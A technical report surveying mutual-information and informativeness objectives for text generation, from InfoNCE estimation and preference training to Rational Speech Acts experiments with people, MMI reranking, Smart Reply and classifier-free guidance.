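MI can be estimated by training one model to predict a text alone and another to predict it given its partner, then subtracting the second model's average loss from the first's. Either loss may be too high by an unknown amount, so the estimate is not a guaranteed bound and may be too high or too low. In a simulation with a true MI of 106.3 nats, this method gave 104.2, while InfoNCE with batches of 128 gave only 4.85, its maximum of ln 128. However, every method's settings were tuned against the true MI, which is unknown for real text.

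Other lower bounds lack InfoNCE's ceiling, but their estimates have very high variance. Poole and colleagues combine InfoNCE with one of these bounds, using a parameter α between 0 and 1. The combination raises the ceiling to log(N/α) but also increases the variance. None of the estimators they tested was both accurate and stable when the MI was large and the batch was small.

### Tighter bounds and better results

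Measuring MI more accurately would not necessarily improve training. Tschannen and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits to maximize the estimated MI between the top and bottom halves of each image, then tested a simple classifier on the networks' output. A flexible scoring function gave the tightest bound under one of their two estimators, but the classifier was barely more accurate than on raw pixels. The simplest scoring function they tried gave the loosest bound and the most accurate classification.

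They also maximized the estimate with the reversible networks described earlier, whose true MI cannot change. Both the estimated MI and the classifier's accuracy still rose during training. I think the most likely explanation is that a simple scoring function can only detect information in a simple form, so raising the estimate means putting the information into that form. A listener that understands only ordinary English might similarly push a speaker toward ordinary English, though these experiments were on images.

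Ryu and colleagues have since tested separately how accurately such methods estimate MI and how useful they are for training. InfoNCE's scores cannot serve as estimates of PMI, because adding any function of y to f(x,y) leaves the listener's probabilities unchanged. Their version fixes the scale of the scores by adding a "none of these" option, which is correct when every instruction on the list is unrelated to the output. On benchmarks with a known MI of 2 to 10 bits, it gave the most accurate estimates of the methods they compared. But when they used it to train an image network, a simple classifier on the network's output was right 65.7% of the time, against 66.0% with ordinary InfoNCE.

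### Whose probabilities the score uses

A researcher can compute an informativeness score from the frozen reference model p, the current speaker π, or a separate listener L. This choice determines how the speaker can raise the score.

The frozen model scores a text y for a prompt x as log p(y|x) − log p(y). A given text always gets the same score for a given prompt, so the speaker can raise its score only by changing what it writes. If p(y) is the exact average of p(y|x) over prompts, Bayes' theorem gives a listener p(x|y) from the frozen model, and the average score is a Barber-Agakov lower bound on the current speaker's mutual information.

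Approximating p(y), the probability of a reply averaged over prompts, can make the mutual information estimate wrong. A common approximation is the reply's probability after an empty prompt. Suppose the opening "Sure, here's an answer" has probability 0.3 after every real prompt but 0.003 after an empty one. The opening carries no information about the prompt because it is equally likely after all real prompts, yet it adds log₂(0.3/0.003), or about 6.6 bits, to the estimate.

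If the score log π(y|x) − log π(y) is computed with the current speaker's probabilities, it is open to the manipulation that Nam and colleagues wanted to prevent. Suppose two instructions are equally likely, and a reply has probability 0.2 after the right one and 0.1 after the other. Its PMI is log₂(0.2/0.15), or 0.42 bits. If the speaker lowers the 0.1 to 0.02, the PMI rises to 0.86 bits, although the reply is the same. If an empty prompt stands in for the average, the speaker can raise the score even more by making its usual replies improbable after an empty prompt, which would not change its behavior toward any user. This is a risk for reinforcement learning on a model's own current probabilities.

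With a separate listener, the score is log L(x|y), which does not include the speaker's own probabilities. If the listener is fixed, the score can improve only when the text changes, but if the listener is also learning, or shares parameters with the speaker, the score of the same text can change.

### Comparing language models

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* applies these scores to hundreds of existing models. The researchers took 10,000 fixed prompt-response pairs from each of two instruction-training datasets, Tulu 3 and Infinity-Instruct. For each model, they listed the log-probability of every response given its prompt. The distance between two models' lists approximates the KL divergence between the models. Subtracting each response's log-probability after an empty prompt gives its PMI score, and the average of these scores estimates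 MI. To check the use of an empty prompt, they replaced it with an average over ten unrelated prompts for 26 models. The two sets of MI estimates had a correlation of 0.81.

In three comparisons, further training on Tulu 3 data raised a model's average PMI on Tulu 3 and lowered it on Infinity-Instruct. For one small model, the average rose from 78.2 to 112.4 on Tulu 3 and fell from 50.3 to 46.5 on Infinity-Instruct. The average thus partly reflects how familiar a model is with a dataset. It does not measure how informative the model's own replies are, because it is computed on fixed responses.

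For one of these models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, a round of DPO raised the average PMI on Tulu 3 from 97.3 to 99.6, even though the average log-probability of the responses given their prompts fell from −125.7 to −149.7. The PMI rose only because the responses' log-probability without the prompts fell even further.

### Preference training as a contrast between two responses

With two alternatives, InfoNCE simplifies to log 2 plus the average of log σ(Δ), where Δ is the right answer's score minus the wrong one's. The DPO loss has a similar form, −log σ of a difference between two scores. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) build on this resemblance in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*. They treat the chosen responses as coming from one hypothetical model and the rejected responses as coming from another. They then use a lower bound on the MI between the model in training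 and the "chosen" model to derive, with some approximations, both DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's choices.

This is not the mutual information between prompt and response, because both responses answer the same prompt and neither is favored for indicating which prompt that is. In Nam and colleagues' pairs, by contrast, the rejected response answers a different prompt.

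The MI interpretation seems strained to me even as an account of ordinary preference training. Under the paper's sampling scheme, the bound compares chosen responses with an equal mixture of chosen and rejected ones. That quantity cannot exceed 1 bit, and it does not depend on the model in training, which only supplies the scores. DPO trains the model to pick the preferred response out of a pair. This also makes the model more likely to write such responses, because it uses the same probabilities for picking and writing.

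DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall even as both responses become less probable. Lv and colleagues propose a loss that also scores each response separately against the reference model. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with it, the chosen responses became more probable. The new model beat the DPO model on seven of eight reasoning benchmarks, though by less than a percentage point on five of them.

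They also argue that RLHF cannot give a model new abilities, because a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability. But language models normally give every text a nonzero probability, so this excludes very little. Even a rare response can become the most likely one, as the echo did in the earlier example.

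## Experiments with human speakers and listeners

The main argument for rewarding informativeness is that people already choose their words so that others can work out what they mean. The philosopher Paul Grice made this a rule in 1975 with his maxim of Quantity, which holds that speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more. If people follow the first half of the rule, informativeness is part of good language use, and rewarding it should push a language model toward the way people talk.

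Psychologists usually test this with reference games, in which a speaker and a listener see the same few objects and the listener has to work out from the speaker's description which one the speaker has in mind. The object is the input and the description is the output. The listener doesn't know which object the speaker means, so they need to recover the input from the output. But someone who asks a language model how long to boil an egg already knows the question and gains nothing from being able to recover it from the answer. Reference games can therefore support rewarding a speaker for conveying what the listener needs to learn, which is often something other than the instruction.

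### The Rational Speech Acts model

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, proposed what researchers now call the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model. It has three layers. At the bottom is a literal listener, who hears a word w and picks at random among the objects it is true of. If there are |w| such objects,

L₀(o|w) = 1/|w| when w is true of object o, and 0 otherwise.

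Next comes a pragmatic speaker, who prefers words that would lead this listener to the right object and that take little effort to say:

U(w,o) = log L₀(o|w) − cost(w), and S₁(w|o) ∝ exp(α U(w,o)).

The sign ∝ means that one divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1, and α sets how strongly the speaker favors the better words. This is the KL-regularized optimum again, with α in place of 1/β and cheap words in place of words that the reference model finds probable. At the top is a pragmatic listener, who uses Bayes' theorem to reason back from the word to the object, starting from the probability P(o) that anyone would mention that object at all:

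L₁(o|w) ∝ P(o) S₁(w|o).

In a game with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, the speaker may say one word. "Blue" and "square" are each true of two objects, "circle" and "green" of one. In their *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), Frank and Goodman show that with α = 1 and equal costs, the speaker chooses each true word in proportion to 1/|w|, where |w| is the number of objects the word is true of. For the blue circle, "circle" has a weight of 1 and "blue" ½, so the speaker says "circle" two-thirds of the time.

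| Object | "blue" | "square" | "circle" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Green square | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Suppose the listener hears "blue" and all three objects are equally likely beforehand. The blue square has a weight of 1/2 and the blue circle a weight of 1/3, so the listener should give the blue square a probability of 60%. The literal listener would give it only 50%, because it doesn't consider that a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

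The mutual information between object and word also rises, from 0.92 bits for a speaker who picks a true word at random to 1.05 bits for the pragmatic speaker. The maximum for three equally likely objects is 1.58 bits.

The starting probabilities can easily outweigh this reasoning. If the blue circle is eye-catching enough that people are twice as likely to mention it as the blue square, then when the same listener hears "blue", they should choose the circle, with a probability of 57%.

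### How people play the game

Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people online and showed each of them a single set of three objects. They asked 206 people to bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object, and 263 to bet on which object a speaker meant by a given word. The other 276 bet on which object a speaker meant by a word they didn't know, which gave an estimate of P(o). The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the speakers' average bets and 0.99 with the listeners'. Some of the listeners' bets were easy to predict, since a word like "circle" leaves no doubt when there is only one circle. Without the predictions of 0% and 100%, the correlation for listeners was 0.87.

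Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, asked how much of this fit came from the top layer. They calculated that only about 17% of the original trials resembled the game above, in which reasoning about the speaker can single out an object. In about a third, the word fitted only one object, and in about 40%, reasoning could not determine which object was meant. They then reran the game with 3,374 people and compared RSA with a simpler model, in which listeners consider only the objects that fit the word and choose based on how noticeable each one is. The simpler model did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.87.

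The most important trials showed a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. If all three objects are equally likely at the start, RSA predicts that 60% of listeners will choose the blue boot, whether they hear "blue" or "boot". In three successive experiments, 49%, 64% and 61% chose it after "blue", but only 46%, 45% and 37% did after "boot". In the last experiment, Sikos and colleagues told people that they had to communicate with a partner to disarm a bomb. People found this more engaging, but they didn't reason much better.

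The speaker's half of the model matters more for an objective that rewards the speaker, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with speakers' choices. When the target was the blue mitt, 94% chose "mitt" over "blue", and when it was the green boot, 90% chose "green" over "boot". Speakers chose the more informative word much more often than the model predicts at α = 1, which is 67% in both cases. Matching their choices would require an α between 3 and 4. The correlation is high despite this gap because it only requires predictions and choices to rise and fall together.

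A listener can also find the right object for the wrong reason. Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning*, used a game in which the messages were pictures, such as a red hat, and the objects were monsters and robots wearing hats or scarves. When asked afterwards to explain their choices, some people said they had picked the robot because its hat faced the same way as the hat in the message. On the easier trials, 33 of the 38 people who went by visual resemblance chose the right object both times they saw the trial, about the same rate as people who reasoned about what else the speaker could have said (78 of 88). When Mayn and Demberg redesigned the pictures to remove such cues, people appeared somewhat less skilled at reasoning. The direction of the hat worked much like a stylistic fingerprint, and the success rate alone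 would not have shown that people were relying on it.

### Redundant words

People often break the second half of Grice's rule. If a speaker wants a small blue pin and the other two pins are a big blue one and a big red one, "the small pin" is enough. *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) discusses earlier experiments in which speakers added the color in 79% of such cases. When color alone was enough, they added the size in only 7%.

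The basic RSA model can't explain this. "Small" and "small blue" both single out the pin, so they are equally informative, and any penalty per word favors the shorter one. Degen and colleagues therefore let words fit objects to a degree. In their example, a size word has a fit of 0.8 with objects it describes and 0.2 with others, because people can disagree about what counts as small. For a color word, the values are 0.99 and 0.01, and a phrase gets the product of its words' values. The literal listener's probabilities in the example are the exponentials of these values divided by their sum. The listener then picks the right pin with a probability of 0.48 after hearing "small" and 0.50 after "small blue". For the big red pin, the probability is 0.57 after "red" and 0.52 after "big red".

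With a weight of 30 on informativeness and no penalty for extra words, this speaker says "small blue" 79% of the time. Degen and colleagues chose the values 0.8 and 0.99 to match the experiments, so the match is not evidence for the model. The conditions under which people add the extra word are better evidence. When pictures of furniture varied more, speakers mentioned an unnecessary color more often, rising from 4% to 24% of cases in one experiment and from 9% to 18% in another. People hardly ever call the only banana in view "the yellow banana", but they nearly always say "the blue banana" if it is blue.

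Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?*, found that speakers use redundant color words more often in multicolored displays than in single-color ones, and more often in English than in Spanish. This makes sense if speakers use them to speed up the listener's search, since English puts the color before the noun and Spanish puts it after.

Giles, Rubio-Fernandez and Mollica (2026), in *Search Efficiency Drives Reference Production Across Modalities, But Colour Is Special*, tested this idea with 72 people who described falling baseball bats to an imaginary co-worker. The speakers could see each bat's color and hear its material when it landed. The researchers first measured which colors and sounds each person found hard to tell apart, then varied whether the difference the speaker needed to mention was easy or hard to notice. When it was hard to notice, the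 odds of adding a redundant word for an easy difference were about 2.6 times as high. But the odds of adding a redundant word were also about four times as high for color as for material, and a second experiment with 97 people ruled out the usual explanations for that. So some redundancy seems to help the listener, and some looks like a habit of mentioning color.

This redundancy differs from keyword stuffing because people add only one true adjective, in its normal place, and saying it takes effort. A language model makes no such effort, so a KL penalty or something similar has to substitute for it.

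### What repeated reasoning optimizes

The layers of the RSA model need not stop at three. A second speaker can reason about the pragmatic listener, a third listener about that speaker, and so on. Many researchers assumed that each round makes communication more successful. Zaslavsky and colleagues showed that this is wrong. What the rounds improve is the sum from their earlier analysis,

H(Y|X) + α × average utility,

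and no step by either side ever lowers it. The listener has no influence on H(Y|X), so the listener's step can only raise the average utility. The speaker's step may sacrifice some utility for more variety in the words for each object. In a simulation with three words that each fitted all three objects to some degree, utility rose over the rounds with α = 1.2 and fell with α = 0.9.

In the game with the blue and green shapes, this is far from maximizing informativeness. At α = 1, further rounds raise the listener's belief in the blue square from 60% to 64%, and it eventually converges to 67%. By then the speaker uses all four words equally often. When costs are equal and the listener updates to match the speaker, the sum at α = 1 equals H(Y) minus a constant, so it is largest when the four words are equally common. The mutual information is then 1.13 bits. A speaker who only wanted to be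 informative would always say "circle" for the circle and "green" for the green square. The listener would then never make a mistake, and the mutual information would be 1.58 bits.

Zaslavsky and colleagues also propose a variant from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that asks how few bits are enough for a given quality of communication. Their speaker and listener together minimize

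I(X;Y) − α × average utility.

Mutual information is a penalty here, the number of bits the speaker has to convey, and the only reward is for being understood. If words carry no penalty of their own and the listener adapts to the speaker, the whole expression equals (1 − α) I(X;Y) + α H(X), so the speaker and listener still maximize mutual information when α is above 1 and minimize it when α is below 1.

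The RSA and rate-distortion versions differ most in how they handle a vague word. Zaslavsky and colleagues added the word "friend", which was true of every person in the game. With α = 0.5, the RSA speaker used all the words almost equally often, while the rate-distortion speaker said "friend" every time. Experiments have not settled which version better matches how people behave. On data from an earlier online game with faces, the best RSA model had a correlation of 0.98 with listeners' choices after one round, and the best rate-distortion model had 0.97 after five. In nearly every case, the fit got worse with many more rounds.

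Deeper reasoning can also make a speaker too brief. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024) simulated games with five images and a listener that had learned the words imperfectly. A speaker that reasoned about a literal listener used 1.24 words on average, and one that reasoned two layers further used 1.09. The same pragmatic listener picked the right image 85.6% of the time with the first speaker and 81.2% with the second. The second speaker left out words that only a listener with perfect knowledge of the language could do without.

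### People as listeners for a neural speaker

In the games so far, the speaker chose from a handful of words. Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, let a neural network write whole sentences and tested them on people. They used a collection of 10,020 cartoon scenes with captions that people had written for each scene on its own. From these they trained a speaker to caption a scene and a listener to tell which of two scenes a caption belonged to. To describe a scene, the system drew 100 captions from the speaker and chose the one with the highest value of

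speaker's probability^λ × listener's probability^(1−λ).

Here λ weights the speaker, the reverse of its role in Li and colleagues' formula. People then saw the caption with two scenes and had to choose the right one, so guessing would succeed half the time.

| Method | All pairs | Pairs with one difference |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning without regard to the other scene | 64% | 53% |
| An earlier method that trains the captioner on contrasts | 69% | 58% |
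| Choosing captions with the listener | 81% | 68% |

Andreas and Klein worried that a speaker might find sentences that make the neural listener respond correctly but no longer resemble human language. With λ = 0, when only the listener's score counted, people understood the captions best but found them less fluent. Raising λ to 0.02 brought fluency up to 4.8 out of 5, the same as for ordinary captions, and barely reduced accuracy. At higher values, the captions became more generic.

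People's accuracy also rose with the number of candidates, from 66% with one to 75% with 10, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000. Unlike in the earlier reranking example, no candidate in a long list could simply copy the input, because the input was a picture and the output was a sentence. Each game also required at most 1 bit of information, so naming one object was often enough and adding more keywords would have helped little. The experiment shows that a listener's score can make descriptions more useful to people, but it barely tests the problems of restating the input and stuffing the output with keywords.

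### Learning from what people do

Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021), in *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, went further by changing the speaker itself, with people as listeners. In their game, two players move around a 3D landscape and collect sets of cards. A program planned a path for the human player, and a neural network turned the plan into an instruction, such as to go to a certain card near a certain landmark. The person saw only the instruction and the view ahead, so the path they took showed how much of the plan they had recovered.

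After each instruction, the person said whether they had carried it out correctly and whether it was grammatical. If either answer was no, the instruction became a negative example for that plan. If both were yes and the person had followed the plan, it became a positive example. If both were yes but the person had taken a different path, the researchers paired the instruction with that path, so that the network learned what its words meant to people.

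The network was first trained on 7,147 examples from games between people, then retrained after each of 14 rounds of play. In total, people received 27,031 instructions.

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| People completed the planned task | 44.7% | 79.3% |
| People judged the instruction grammatical | 88.9% | 99.2% |
| Instructions with errors | 68.5% | 26.8% |

Players' practice doesn't explain the improvement. When Kojima and colleagues brought back the original network in the last round, people completed only 45.1% of its tasks. Training the original network for longer on its original data raised this only to 49.6%.

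The language did not deteriorate into keywords, which is a risk when a speaker learns from a listener's success, perhaps partly because people could reject ungrammatical instructions directly. But from round to round the network's vocabulary shrank and its instructions became shorter, and it began to leave out landmarks that people needed to find a card. Of 100 faulty instructions sampled from the first round, 8 were too vague, compared with 26 of 100 from the last. Because faulty instructions had become much rarer, the share of all instructions that were too vague rose only from about 5% to 7%. Most other errors became far less common.

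Kojima and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the vocabulary loss. One is that the network increasingly trained on its own sentences, which reinforced the words it already favored. A version that learned only from positive examples lost vocabulary faster, so the negative examples may have slowed the loss. The other is that players make up for incomplete instructions. If an instruction leaves out the landmark, a cooperative player has to search for the card, but the network still gets full credit when the player finds it.

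## Decoding experiments that rescore a fixed model's candidates

Li and colleagues used mutual information only to choose among an ordinary network's replies, a method called maximum mutual information (MMI) decoding. This let them try different weightings in the score without retraining the network. DialoGPT's developers, however, later tried training their dialogue model on the same score.

### One score in two forms

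The anti-language-model score takes a reply's log-probability after the message and subtracts part of its log-probability as a sentence on its own:

log p(y|x) − λ log p(y).

If we replace log p(y) in log p(y|x) − λ log p(y) with log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log p(x|y), and leave out log p(x), we get (1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y). This is the mixture of speaker and listener from the start of the report, and I will call it the listener score.

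In practice the two scores can rank replies differently, because the networks that estimate the probabilities make different errors. The scores also enter the search at different points. Since log p(y) builds up word by word, the anti-language-model score can steer the search as it goes. The listener needs a finished reply, so the program has to produce a list first:

1. A beam search keeps the 200 best unfinished replies. At each step it extends each of them in 200 ways, moves any that have ended to the list, and keeps the best 200 of the rest. Replies can have at most 20 words.
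2. The listener computes log p(x|y) for every reply on the list.
3. The program combines this with log p(y|x) and a bonus for each word, and outputs the reply with the highest total. Without the bonus, short replies would have an advantage, because every extra word lowers a reply's probability.

Li and colleagues chose the weights that gave the best BLEU score on a separate set of conversations. BLEU measures how many word sequences a text shares with texts that people wrote.

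### Ungrammatical replies and a repair

Subtracting log p(y) penalizes all fluent English, not just "I don't know". This should do no harm while λ is below 1, because log p(y|x) should penalize bad grammar more than the subtraction rewards it. But Li and colleagues found that the program tended to select ungrammatical replies whose probability the reply network had overestimated.

This can happen as in the following example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose the right next word has probability 0.3 with or without the message, while a wrong word has probability 0.001 under the reply network and 0.00001 under the language model. The wrong word scores higher once λ passes about 0.55. Networks estimate the probabilities of rare words only roughly, so a hundredfold gap like this can be entirely estimation error.

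The fix was to subtract the language model's log-probability only for the first few words. Those words largely determine the rest of the reply, so the penalty is most effective there at preventing a generic one. The ungrammatical stretches tended to come later, especially in long sentences, where the message had less influence on the network. Reducing the penalty gradually worked no better than cutting it off abruptly.

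### Results on Twitter and film dialogue

Li and colleagues tested both scores on Twitter conversations and film dialogue. They reported BLEU and distinct-2, which is the number of different word pairs in the replies divided by the total number of words.

| How the program chose | Twitter: BLEU | Twitter: distinct-2 | Films: BLEU | Films: distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest reply | 4.31 | 0.107 | 1.28 | 0.0136 |
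| Anti-language-model score | 4.86 | 0.175 | 1.74 | 0.066 |
| Listener score | 5.22 | 0.270 | 1.44 | 0.0303 |

The listener score did best on Twitter, and the anti-language-model score on films. Li and colleagues think the film network's candidate lists were too dull for reranking to help much. Four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of that network's ordinary replies. Reranking did not need very long lists. On Twitter, cutting the beam from 200 to 20 still left 173 candidates on average and lowered BLEU by only 0.14 points.

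People also compared pairs of replies to 1,000 Twitter messages, with five judges for each pair. They preferred the replies chosen with the listener score to the most likely replies by an average of 0.11, where zero is a tie and the 95% confidence interval is 0.07 to 0.14. But Li and colleagues had told the judges to prefer specific replies, so the comparison partly tests whether the method did what it was designed to do. Other judges rated the overall quality of the listener-score replies at 3.84 out of 5, but there is no such rating of the most likely replies to compare it with.

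The judges did not always prefer more varied replies. An older system based on machine translation had a distinct-2 of 0.351, higher than any in the table, but the judges liked its replies much less.

In a random sample of film replies, rescoring with the anti-language-model score produced some less generic replies, but they were not always more relevant. For "How much time do you have here?", the ordinary network's reply was "I don't know", while rescoring gave "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." For "I'm losing my grip", rescoring gave "I'm the only one in the world", which is less generic than the ordinary reply but hardly more relevant.

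### Two products that used the correction

Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) describes a prototype of Smart Reply, a feature that suggests short answers to emails. The prototype tended to suggest "I love you" for almost any email. Google's engineers fixed this by normalizing each reply's likelihood by a measure of its prior probability, the same idea as the anti-language-model score.

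Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, call the correction "light normalization". For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", it pushed "Yes!" out of the top ten. The other suggestions were still nearly all ways of saying yes, because a score that favors replies specific to a message can still favor several with the same meaning. They therefore added a step that removes paraphrases and makes room for a negative answer. When they turned this step off, people clicked on suggestions about 7.5% less often.

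Kannan and colleagues report no such test for the normalization. Smart Reply helped to write 10% of replies in the mobile version of Google's Inbox app, and about 12% by 2017 (Strope and Kurzweil, *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*), but it is not known how much of this was due to the normalization. The product also avoided most of the risks, because it could only suggest replies from a prepared set of common sentences and so could not copy an email or string keywords together.

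Amazon's Echo Look, a camera that commented on people's outfits, had to generate its comments. In *Generating Diverse and Informative Natural Language Fashion Feedback*, Sadeh, Fritz and colleagues (2019) found that a standard image-captioning network gave vague praise such as "Your outfit fits you well". Using the anti-language-model score at λ = 0.4 raised the share of unique sentences from 43% to 85% for praise and from 34% to 74% for tips.

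Language mistakes also became more common, such as "Add a black striped black jacket" and "Swap your black leggings for black leggings", which look like mild keyword stuffing. Sadeh and colleagues filtered out such repetitions and switched the penalty off after 11 words of praise or 16 words of a tip. Fashion specialists then judged 89% of the generated praise to be free of mistakes and written by a person, compared with 86% of the praise that specialists had written. When they could also see the outfit, they accepted 83% of the generated praise and 88% of the specialists' praise.

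### Tasks in which the output should contain the input

A good translation preserves the content of the original, so being able to recover the input from the translation is close to what people want. Li and Jurafsky (2016), in *Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation*, reranked candidate translations with a network that translates in the opposite direction. This raised BLEU from 20.9 to 21.8 for their best English-German system.

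They then added log p(y), which the dialogue work had subtracted, so the final score is no longer mutual information. BLEU rose again, to 22.1. Translation seems to benefit from rewarding fluency and to have less need for penalizing common sentences. Making the candidates more varied raised BLEU further, to 22.6. The lists averaged about 2,500 translations per sentence on the development set, but most differed only in punctuation or small changes to words.

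Some of these gains could come simply from combining two networks. *Pragmatically Informative Text Generation* (Shen, Fried and colleagues, 2019) checked for this. Its original network turned lists of facts about restaurants into descriptions but often left facts out. One remedy was a reconstructor, a listener that guesses each fact from the finished description. Using the reconstructor to help choose among candidates raised BLEU from 66.52 to 68.60, while combining two copies of the original network lowered it to 65.93. With the reconstructor, the descriptions also mentioned all six types of fact more often.

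The other remedy was a distractor, a contrast set with one alternative. The alternative omits every fact in the true list and fills in common values for the attributes that list lacks, such as a location near Burger King. After each word, the program estimates whether the text so far describes the true list or the alternative, and favors words that point to the true list. This raised BLEU to 67.76.

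The alternative used affected what the descriptions mentioned, as the analysis of InfoNCE would suggest. When the alternative lacked only the type of food, the share of descriptions that mentioned the food rose from 88% to 100%, and the share that mentioned whether the restaurant was family-friendly fell from 50% to 45%.

Restating is acceptable here because the task is to restate the facts. In summaries it can be a failure, and standard metrics barely detect it. On news articles, the distractor method raised ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, from 40.88 to 41.39, and METEOR, another measure of overlap, from 20.38 to 21.70. Copying the first three sentences of each article scored 40.34 on ROUGE-1 and 22.21 on METEOR, which is higher than the distractor method's METEOR score.

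### Choosing a route that explains the instruction

Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, applied reranking to actions. A simulated agent in a building has to follow an instruction, such as to go down the stairs and stop by the sink. One network proposes up to 40 routes. A second network, trained to describe routes, computes how likely the instruction is given each route. Fried and colleagues call this second network the speaker, but here it serves as a listener because it recovers the instruction from the output.

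Without searching over routes, the agent stopped within 3 meters of the goal 24.6% of the time in buildings new to it. Searching and taking the most likely route raised this to 30.5%, and reranking raised it to 39.3%. The best weight on the listener was 0.95, and using the listener alone was nearly as good.

In one example, the ordinary agent was supposed to stop in front of a bed, but it went through the wrong door and stopped at a table that looked like a bed. Reranking chose the route to the actual bed. *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (2017) had already reported that this kind of reasoning helps with both giving and following instructions.

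A route contains no words, so the agent cannot copy the instruction or stuff its output with keywords. To make the instruction recoverable from the route, the agent more or less has to follow it. The search also keeps only routes that differ in final position or heading, which avoids the near-duplicates that Li and Jurafsky found in translation.

The drawback is that the agent needs to compare routes before it takes one. In a competition that required physically plausible movement, Fried and colleagues' agent traveled about 1,257 meters on average, while people needed about 12.

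### Choosing a prompt without knowing the answers

Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, used MI to choose among 20 prompt templates they wrote for each of eight datasets. For each template, they ran a language model on 500 questions and estimated the MI between questions and answers, which is high when the model is confident in each answer but its answers vary across questions.

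With the largest version of GPT-3, the template with the highest MI was the most accurate on three of the eight datasets. On average, its accuracy was 90% of the way from the templates' mean to the best. Even two unlabeled questions were enough to choose a template far better than average.

This success depends on the candidate templates, because a template that made the model swap "yes" and "no" would have just as high an MI as one that didn't. Sensible templates written by people rarely do this, and Sorensen and colleagues also checked a few outputs before computing anything. Even so, on two datasets the result depended heavily on a single good template. Sorensen and colleagues warn that high MI does not guarantee high accuracy, and suggest combining the answers from the five best templates.

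### Rescoring every token

Newer methods apply the subtraction to large language models at each token. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) studied models that ignore a document in the prompt when it contradicts what they learned in training. When given a text listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022 and asked how many times Argentina had won, LLaMA answered "Two".

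Their method, context-aware decoding, computes each token's probability with the document c and without it. It then samples from a distribution proportional to

p(y|c,x) × [p(y|c,x) / p(y|x)]^α,

where y is the next token and x is the question together with the answer so far. The logarithm of the ratio is the conditional PMI between the document and the token. Suppose "Two" has probability 0.5 with the document and 0.8 without it, while "Three" has 0.4 with it and 0.1 without it. With α = 1, "Three" becomes about five times as likely as "Two".

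| Test of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents with the true answer swapped for another | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| Proverbs that must end in an unusual word | 25.8% | 50.6% |
| Questions about unaltered documents | 23.8% | 34.0% |
| Factual consistency of news summaries (score) | 76.8 | 87.8 |

In the first test, the answer counted as correct is false in the real world. The method makes a model rely more on the document, which helps only if the document is reliable. It can also hurt a model already trained on the same material. The 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 had trained on the unaltered question dataset, and the method lowered its score on that dataset from 85.5% to 82.5%.

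The extra computation can be small. According to *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023), the model processes the query and the output twice but the document only once. With a 1,000-token document, a 20-token query and a 100-token summary, this adds about 11% to the computation.

Classifier-free guidance, which researchers first developed for image generators, does the same with the whole prompt. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to text. They score each token by

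log p(y) + γ [log p(y|x) − log p(y)],

so γ = 1 is ordinary decoding and higher values give the prompt more weight. Dividing this score by γ gives the anti-language-model score with λ = (γ − 1)/γ. For context-aware decoding, the equivalent is λ = α/(1 + α).

| Use | Original setting | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on benchmarks | γ = 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Context-aware decoding for summaries | α = 0.5 | 0.33 |
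| Context-aware decoding for altered documents and proverbs | α = 1 | 0.5 |
| Guidance in a chatbot example | γ = 5 | 0.8 |

The equivalence is only about ranking. Guidance also multiplies the score by γ, which concentrates sampling on the top tokens.

With γ = 1.5, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. Scores on most other benchmarks rose too, but its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56.0% to 52.7%, and all the LLaMA models did worse on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns.

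Sanchez and colleagues also replaced p(y) with the token's probability under a different prompt, called a negative prompt. This rewards only what distinguishes one instruction from the other, as a contrast set with one alternative would. In a blind test, people preferred a chatbot's guided answers 75% of the time.

### What happens when guidance is too strong

Applying guidance to whole texts would mean sampling in proportion to p(y|x) × p(x|y)^(γ−1). This is the formula for the best speaker under a KL penalty, with γ − 1 in place of 1/β. Applying guidance token by token only approximates this, but quality should still rise at first and then fall as γ increases.

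Sanchez and colleagues found this pattern when models reasoned through arithmetic problems step by step. With a little guidance, more outputs ended in a properly formatted answer and more were correct. With strong guidance, the answers stayed properly formatted but more of them were wrong. The format is easy to infer from the prompt, so a model can get it right without solving the problem.

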